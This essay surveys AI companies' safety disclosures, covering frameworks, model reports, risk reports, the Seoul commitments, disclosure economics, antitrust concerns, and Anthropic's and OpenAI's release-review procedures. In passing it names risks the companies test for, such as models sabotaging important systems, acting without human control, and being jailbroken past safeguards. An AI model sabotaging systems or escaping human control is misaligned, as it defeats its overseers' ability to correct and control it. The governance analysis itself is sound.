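# What AI companies disclose about their internal safety reviews, and why the disclosures are hard to compare

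## What companies publish about AI safety

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test and review new models before releasing them. They publish policies, test results, yearly reports, and answers to questionnaires about that work. Most of what the public knows about the reviews comes from these documents, and the companies write nearly all of them.

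Take Claude Opus 4.7, which the American company Anthropic released in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's own policy has it assess a model's dangerous abilities, and the protections around them, so putting the model on sale amounted to a statement that it had passed internal review. A reader looking for the grounds could find quite a lot. Much of it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology:

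- the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic sets out how it will handle severe risks from its models;
- a system card for Opus 4.7, with the results of its tests;
- a risk report, in which the company argues how much danger its models pose taken together;
- the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers Anthropic's duties under Californian and European law;
- a "constitution" of January 2026 that describes how Claude ought to behave;
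- three reports from 2025 on people who misused Claude, and a web page with counts of banned accounts;
- answers to questionnaires from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and from the Future of Life Institute itself.

Anthropic wrote all of these documents. How strongly they support the claim that the review was sound depends on what each kind of document can show, and the kinds are easy to confuse.

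### Promises, records and summaries

In a safety framework, a company commits, ahead of any particular release, to how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists seven such titles for what is basically one type of document.

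Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern. The company describes a route to catastrophe, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and adds barriers to misuse. The company holds the model back until those safeguards are ready.

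Not every framework has all of these parts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, surveyed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities.

When a company publishes a safety framework, outsiders can accuse it of breaking its word. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies, puts OpenAI's February 2026 release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex under the heading "Evading the rules". Whether or not that charge is fair, nobody could have made it if OpenAI had published no rules. But a framework is not evidence that the company followed it. Stelling and colleagues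 give this as a limitation of their study, since a company may do less or more than its framework says.

It can also be unclear which version of a policy applied. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Version numbers do not reflect every change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, found nine files that companies had replaced with a different text at the same web address or under the same version label.

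A company publishes a model report, usually called a "system card" or "model card", with a particular model. The report describes the tests the company ran, the results and the safeguards in place. The format goes back to a 2019 proposal by researchers for a short standard sheet to accompany any trained model, though some reports now run to hundreds of pages. For a reader of the Opus 4.7 announcement, the model report is the closest thing to evidence available. Zhu left model reports out of the study of frameworks because they describe what a company did at one point in time, while a framework is a standing commitment. A model report cannot cover tests the company never ran, and it goes out of date when the company changes the model or its safeguards. The company also decides how much to fill in, and Zhu cites an analysis of 32,111 model cards that found them very unevenly completed.

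Behaviour specifications, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, describe what a company wants its model to do. They are often published alongside the model report, and readers can mistake them for results. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies it assessed, Anthropic and OpenAI, had a detailed specification, and that Meta had promised one.

In a risk report, a company argues for a conclusion about how much risk remains once its safeguards are counted. The report covers the company's models as a whole, including those its staff use before the public can, while a model report covers one release. Anthropic's policy has called for risk reports at regular intervals since version 3.0, of February 2026. These reports are useful to outsiders because they lay out the company's reasoning, which critics can check for weak steps, but the evidence behind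 each step stays private unless the company releases it.

Large companies with many products, especially Microsoft and Google, publish annual responsibility reports that summarise how they govern AI in areas such as search, office software and cloud services. The reports describe who is responsible, what the review stages are, what training staff receive and which tools the company has built. Readers learn that a review process exists and roughly how it is organised, but they usually cannot trace a named product through it and see what the reviewers found. A company could accurately describe a good programme in a year when its reviews missed a problem with one of its products.

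Legal compliance documents are newer. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes, among other things, how staff decide whether an event counts as a serious incident, who takes charge, and how the company reports to the authorities by the legal deadline. A regulator can hold a company to such a document in a way that nobody can with a voluntary pledge. Zhu found that Anthropic had listed the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 but had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers could see what changes the company reported but could not confirm them. Some compliance documents never become public because the European rules have companies send them to a regulator, the EU's AI Office.

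Finally, companies answer questionnaires from outside organizations. Since February 2025 the OECD has run one on AI safety practices, drawn up under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and it publishes the replies in full. The Future of Life Institute also surveys companies. Every company gets the same questions, and the answers can reveal which safety practices a company lacks, something companies seldom publicize. In its reply to the Institute, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities.

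But these questionnaires have two weaknesses. The first is that companies can decline to answer. Five of the nine answered the Institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai), and only the first three of those had answered the OECD. The second is that the answers are the companies' own accounts. For example, the Institute records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's survey response.

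### From principles to frameworks

Companies introduced these kinds of documents over about eight years, each in response to a different demand. In 2018 Google and Microsoft each published general principles for AI, covering matters such as fairness, safety and accountability. In 2019 Google began issuing yearly reports on how it applied its principles. Such principles committed a company to very little and did not define when a model would be too dangerous to release.

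In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies later joined them. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Companies had already been publishing model reports, a practice borrowed from research, and now they had also promised a government that they would.

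METR proposed the concept of a safety framework, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2024).

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies agreed to assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they had chosen them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold,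 they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They promised to give public reasons whenever they changed their approach, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in assessing their models.

The commitments had no enforcement mechanism. Since 2025, laws in the EU and California have provided some enforcement. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework on their websites, as the Governor of California (2025) announced. Companies have also continued to make voluntary pledges. In September 2026, six American companies signed one at the White House on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

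### Who kept the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies originally made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have since joined. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions in February 2025. Twelve of the twenty companies have published a safety framework. METR keeps a running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that categorizes them.

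| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Signed and published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

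METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, and Zhu worked from the same twelve in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, confirmed that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important Chinese developers, never signed and have not published one either.

A company with a blank entry in the table may still have a policy. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to keep a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public cannot read. The Seoul text also applies only to "frontier" systems, those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and a smaller company could argue that it has none.

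Publishing a framework fulfilled only part of the promise. Shortly after the Paris deadline, the Midas Project reviewed the original sixteen signers and judged that most of them, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every component, according to a press release published by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Zhu found that xAI had revised its framework four times without including any account of what had changed, though the signers had promised to give reasons. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near a danger threshold. Such pledges were central to what the companies undertook at Seoul, and a count of published frameworks doesn't show whether they have been weakened or dropped.

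### What a comparison needs

A reader of the Opus 4.7 documents may want to know whether Anthropic reviewed its model more strictly than OpenAI reviewed GPT-5.5, its flagship in the same months. Both companies have a framework and publish model reports, but these would answer the question only if three conditions held.

Companies' statements that they followed their safety frameworks are comparable only if the frameworks cover the same risks, and METR's survey shows how much they can differ. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, focused on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Both companies could truthfully report full compliance, but their reports would cover almost entirely different risks.

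Companies would have to measure risk in the same way for their disclosures to be comparable. METR noted that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical scores from standard tests, while Microsoft uses thresholds described in words because it considers the science too young for anything more rigid. There may be good reasons for either choice, but readers cannot compare a score with a verbal judgement to tell which model is more dangerous. Even a comparison of two scores means little unless the testers gave both models the same tasks, tools and time.

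Comparing safety reviews also requires a way for people outside the company to check them. Without one, readers can only compare how well companies write about their reviews. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), summarising a report by an international group of experts, describes the commitments in company frameworks as "difficult to verify externally" and their implementation as mixed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls for test evidence that is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", and for safety commitments that outsiders can check and follow over time. Chinese institutions led that work, with a co-lead from Cambridge and contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei.

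## Why companies publish, and why they hold back

Companies wrote many of their safety documents before any law required them to, and some large developers still publish almost nothing. Some companies seem to benefit from publishing, while others judge that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Companies readily discuss the benefits, but readers have to infer the drawbacks mostly from what companies leave out.

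### What companies gain

In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the blog post introducing its third yearly responsibility report, Microsoft justified its programme mainly in terms of trust. It wrote that confidence in the reliability and security of AI systems is becoming "an essential prerequisite" for wide adoption. It added that organisations increasingly have to demonstrate responsible practice, and pointed to its certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a bank that buys Copilot can show the certificate to its own auditors. This sales motive fits a finding in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies each year on how much they disclose, that companies selling to businesses are considerably more open than the rest.

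Anthropic also wants to influence what its rivals do. Many other companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic lists safeguards it wants the whole industry to adopt. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better than its own and costs about the same.

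Lawmakers also drew on the frameworks, which Williams and Freund describe as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A company gains by publishing early because it has little to change if its existing practice becomes the legal minimum. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies had first wanted the federal government to oversee it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside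 the Trump administration.

California and the EU now require some disclosures, which is reason enough for companies to make them. A company that breaks California's law risks a fine.

Evidence that companies publish to attract staff or reassure investors is weaker, and Microsoft's post mentions neither motive. Some employees do care about safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that senior staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. A company that wants to hire or keep such people has a reason to show them serious safety reviews, and Anthropic lets staff with ordinary clearance read its risk reports without redactions.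 A convincing safety report might also reassure investors who worry about lawsuits or new regulation, but that is a guess based on general economics.

Many companies publish little, which suggests that these benefits aren't large for every company. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by researchers behind the index, attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. Meta released its flagship model Llama 4 without a technical report. Google was so late with the model report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Stanford CRFM asks companies to submit their own transparency reports for the index, and the share that agreed fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The index also covers topics such as training data and environmental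 impact, so the fall doesn't measure safety disclosure alone.

### Why silence should look bad

Economists have a well-known argument that companies should find it hard to stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom imagined a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or the law forbids false advertising. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume the worst about whatever is missing. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

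In a simple model, the safety of companies' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers pay one unit of money for each point of safety they expect, and they assume that a company that doesn't disclose its score is as safe as the average nondisclosing company. If no company discloses, buyers value each one at 50. A company at 80 can gain 30 by proving its score, and every company above 50 also gains by disclosing, so they all do. The remaining companies lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so those above 25 now gain by disclosing too. This continues until only a company at 0 has nothing to gain.

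If disclosure costs a company 10 in staff time, lost secrets or legal exposure, the company discloses only when its score minus 10 is more than what buyers would pay if it stayed silent.

| Step | Free disclosure: value of a silent company | Companies that gain by disclosing | Disclosure costs 10: value of a silent company | Companies that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | above 50 | 50 | above 60 |
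| 2 | 25 | above 25 | 30 | above 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | above 12.5 | 20 | above 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | above 6.25 | 15 | above 25 |
| End | 0 | above 0 | 10 | above 20 |

The end point can also be found directly. If the cutoff is *t*, silent companies lie between 0 and *t*, so buyers value them at *t*/2. A company exactly at the cutoff earns the same whether it discloses or stays silent, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2, and *t* = 20. For any cost *c*, the cutoff is 2*c*. At a cost of 25, the bottom half of the market stays silent, and at 50 nobody discloses.

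Robert Verrecchia introduced the fixed cost of disclosure in 1983. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises his result that the higher this cost is, the better a company's news must be before it publishes. Richarson also reports Verrecchia's later finding that companies disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. If that carries over to AI, companies with rough and disputable safety tests have less to lose by not publishing the results.

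In 1985 Ronald Dye argued that a company may also stay silent, even if disclosure is free, because buyers may not know whether it has any evidence to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose test sometimes produces no clear result. If the seller learns that the product is bad, he says nothing, and buyers cannot distinguish him from a seller whose test was inconclusive.

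The effect can be large. Take 100 companies that have tested their products and 100 that have not, with safety spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The untested companies have nothing to show, and their average is 50. Among the tested companies, the *t* companies below the cutoff stay silent, with an average of *t*/2. Buyers value a silent company at the average of everyone who is silent, and at the cutoff that must equal *t*:

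(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*) = *t*

The solution is about 41, so about two-fifths of the companies that know their own score hide it. These companies hurt only buyers and the untested companies, whose average they lower.

AI safety breaks the assumptions of the original argument in several ways:

- **Companies can misreport.** Milgrom's salesman could hide data but not falsify it. An outsider usually has no way to check an AI company's account of its own review, so a company at 30 can describe itself in much the same words as a company at 80. Buyers then have reason to discount both.
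- **There is no scale from 0 to 100.** Readers can't rank test scores against verbal judgements, or work out the average of those who stay silent. Microsoft makes the same complaint: "We cannot meaningfully assess progress if every organization measures AI risks differently."
- **Outsiders often can't see that anything is missing.** A model report with no result for some dangerous ability may mean that the company never ran the test, or that it ran the test and disliked the answer. This is Dye's case, and it is probably common, since several safety frameworks don't commit the company to thorough tests.
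- **Buyers aren't the only people at risk.** Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may not care whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. Even perfectly informed customers might not punish a company for silence about that.

The theory still explains why a company with a strong safety programme would want to publish. It gives much less reason to expect competition alone to lead other companies to publish, or to treat a company's silence about a risk as proof that it has something bad to hide.

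### What companies tell only each other

Some of what companies leave out of their public documents they share with rivals. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange certain kinds of safety information in confidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what the agreement covers:

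- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards;
- threats, such as who is trying to break into models or manipulate them, and by what means;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in weapons development, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The agreement lets members use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, designing tests, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. So a member may not use a rival's findings to plan a commercial product.

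The public gets a more general version of what Frontier Model Forum members share privately. The Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it publishes information on capabilities, risks and safety practices on its website while also running the private channel (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The public material includes briefs on how to set thresholds in safety frameworks and how to report biological safety tests. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have privately exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has used these to write guidance and build test sets for prompts that could serve good or harmful ends in biology and cybersecurity. It also plans to share some tools that it considers too sensitive for public release with others outside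 its membership.

The Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member companies but describes none of them, so outsiders can't verify this. The agreement also doesn't cover how a company decided to release a model, or whether it followed its own framework. A member might learn through the Forum that a rival's model has a serious weakness without learning how the rival's reviewers weighed it. Companies outside the Forum, such as xAI and Mistral, learn even less, although the Forum intends to try sharing with other developers of advanced models.

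### Secrets, lawsuits and embarrassment

Security is the most defensible reason for withholding details. If a company describes exactly how its testers got past a filter on biological weapons, it has also published instructions for getting past the filter. A detailed account of how it protects its model weights would likewise help someone trying to steal them. But cutting such passages often removes the details that would show readers how hard the testers tried.

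Companies also withhold information that rivals could use. Amazon, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero in Stanford CRFM's category for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. But security and trade secrecy don't explain every gap. A company could name the executive who approved a release, or say whether the reviewers disagreed, without helping an attacker or a competitor.

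Legal liability gives companies a reason not to write things down at all. A published statement that a company knew about a weakness could later help someone who sues over it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". It advises governments against arrangements in which volunteering a finding triggers a formal duty to report it. Meserole also asked for clearer rules on when information companies volunteer to government agencies might become public. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter duties, so its advice isn't disinterested, but it is plausible that these fears discourage sharing.

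Breaking a public promise is also embarrassing, and Anthropic's experience shows how such a promise can affect the review itself. Under its earlier policy, reaching the next capability thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic later argued this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them, which could mislead the public about the risk. A published rule meant to make the review stricter may therefore have put pressure on reviewers to reach a convenient conclusion.

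When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, some people lost trust in its other promises. A footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the impression that the commitment was binding. DeepSeek has not published a framework, so it had no such promise to retract.

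### The worry about antitrust law

Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from publishing its own test results, but it forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain competition. To make their disclosures comparable, companies would have to coordinate, for example by agreeing on common tests and thresholds. Lawyers worry about the antitrust risk of such agreements between rivals.

Companies may avoid cooperating on safety even where antitrust law would allow it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the mere perception of a possible enforcement action can deter cautious companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already released to the public. In comments to regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, cites this case and the suggestion that antitrust concerns may constrain similar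 work on unreleased models. Evaluations of unreleased models would be more relevant to readers who want to compare pre-release reviews.

A lawsuit made the worry more concrete in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for the sake of safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of subscriptions. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

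Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work, as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The lawsuit's claims are only allegations, and an agreement to slow down is much closer to a classic restraint of trade than an agreement on how to report test results would be. Still, the plaintiffs built much of their case on executives' public statements, so a company lawyer could reasonably conclude that talking publicly about joint safety plans is itself a risk.

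*AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026 by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, presents the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether such cooperation needs special protection. The most common answer was that companies need no formal exemption but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several experts favoured letters in which the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells companies in advance how it views a particular plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law, which is the most encouraging answer for anyone who wants common tests. The Chamber gave quotations but no counts, and it had asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, not about sharing test results.

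The companies may not get much help from Washington. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Antitrust agencies are, however, updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Antitrust concerns reasonably explain caution about joint tests of unreleased models, but they do little to justify a model report that lacks detail.

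### The charge of safetywashing

Critics call it "safetywashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", when a company publishes safety material to look responsible without becoming much safer. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

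Anthropic's risk reports show why the charge is hard to dismiss, even for a company that publishes a lot. Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It promises an outside review of a risk report only if the model meets a very demanding definition of "highly capable" and Anthropic itself considers the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund conclude that in the meantime Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund answer that the company could help create some by committing to work with them.

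Defenders of imperfect publication can point to Williams and Freund's critique, which compared the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy and was possible because both were public. They found that the company had dropped the pause, moved its strongest security standard into a list of recommendations for the industry, and removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. If Anthropic had kept its policy private, it could have made these changes unnoticed.

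There is also some evidence that a published promise can change what a company does. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has described how much effort the company put into building the safeguards the old version required. He works for Anthropic, so he has a stake in how the company is seen, but a company that only wanted to look safe could have made a promise that took less effort to keep.

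Companies can copy a rival's retreat as well as its good practice, which weakens the argument that good practice spreads by imitation. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will adopt risk reports and public safety roadmaps like Anthropic's. They also fear that some will use the February 2026 update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

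## How frontier developers say they decide whether to release a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published an account of how they decide whether to release a model. In all three, staff test the model and write up the results, and senior people inside the company decide. The accounts differ mainly on who can overrule those people and how much the board of directors learns.

### Anthropic

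Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, doesn't require a new risk report just because Anthropic releases a Claude model somewhat better than its last one. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and each covers all the models publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. A model released between reports comes with a system card, but the full argument about its risks can follow months later.

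Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated research than earlier models. Anthropic makes both judgements itself, and the 30 days start only once it has made the second, so its staff could use such a model for some time before outsiders read about the risks.

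Anthropic's policy promises to report tests of what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, but doesn't list the tests. They must address at least four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by models with access to important systems, and the automation of research. The original 2023 policy was more specific and required Anthropic to set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. Anthropic dropped such details in October 2024, arguing that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Those reasons are reasonable, but without the details outsiders have nothing to check the tests against.

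They also leave more to judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in its online log of policy changes that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5.

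Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report. They ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release or further development. The officer also approves "relevant" decisions to develop or release models, so a model released between risk reports should still need the officer's consent. Anthropic doesn't specify who appoints the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

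After approving a risk report, the two send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal criticisms. The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Neither the board nor the trust has to agree before an ordinary release.

Anthropic's board and its trust must both explicitly approve the risk report when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. For example, the company might concede that its new model could help people make weapons, but argue that rivals' models already offer similar help. Anthropic's strongest check therefore applies to the argument that a company under competitive pressure would be most tempted to use.

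Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Unless the trust demands a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only in the narrow case that Williams and Freund criticised. Models count as "highly capable" if they cross the threshold for automating AI research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross this threshold merely by making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. The acceleration would not count if other factors slowed research enough to keep the overall pace the same.

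Outside reviewers also receive the report late, after the executives have approved it and within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. For now, they can criticise a decision publicly but can't delay it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust look at the report.

Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures, though not on whether its judgements were right. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but it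 assessed their seriousness itself. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six.

Anthropic publishes a redacted risk report, from which it may remove passages for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. Inside the company, version 3.4 guarantees the full text to only some employees, at least 200 of them. Other staff with ordinary clearance used to get the full text too, but now receive a lightly redacted copy.

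### OpenAI

OpenAI ties its review more closely to the release. Its rules are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had not published a rewritten version by late November, so version 2 remains the public description of how it decides whether to release a model.

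The review starts when OpenAI plans a new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold its existing safeguards weren't designed for. This includes every new frontier model it plans to release, some agents that only its own staff will use, and changes such as letting customers retrain a model. The steps are as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
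2. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials and attacks by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how severe harm could come about, which safeguard addresses each route, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
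4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes.
5. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.

OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel reports in Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic has since replaced its versions with the risk report, so the two companies' reviews are less alike now than in 2025.

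OpenAI doesn't name the people who write the reports. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can influence decisions but cannot veto them. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and leadership can reject its advice or act without consulting it.

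OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Anthropic's policy doesn't explicitly give its board this power over ordinary releases, but Anthropic sends its board every risk report. OpenAI promises the committee only "visibility into processes" and whatever reports it requires, so OpenAI's directors may have to ask the right questions before they can use their stronger formal power.

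A board's power to block a release may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute wasn't about whether a particular model was safe to release, but directors who want to block a release might expect similar resistance.

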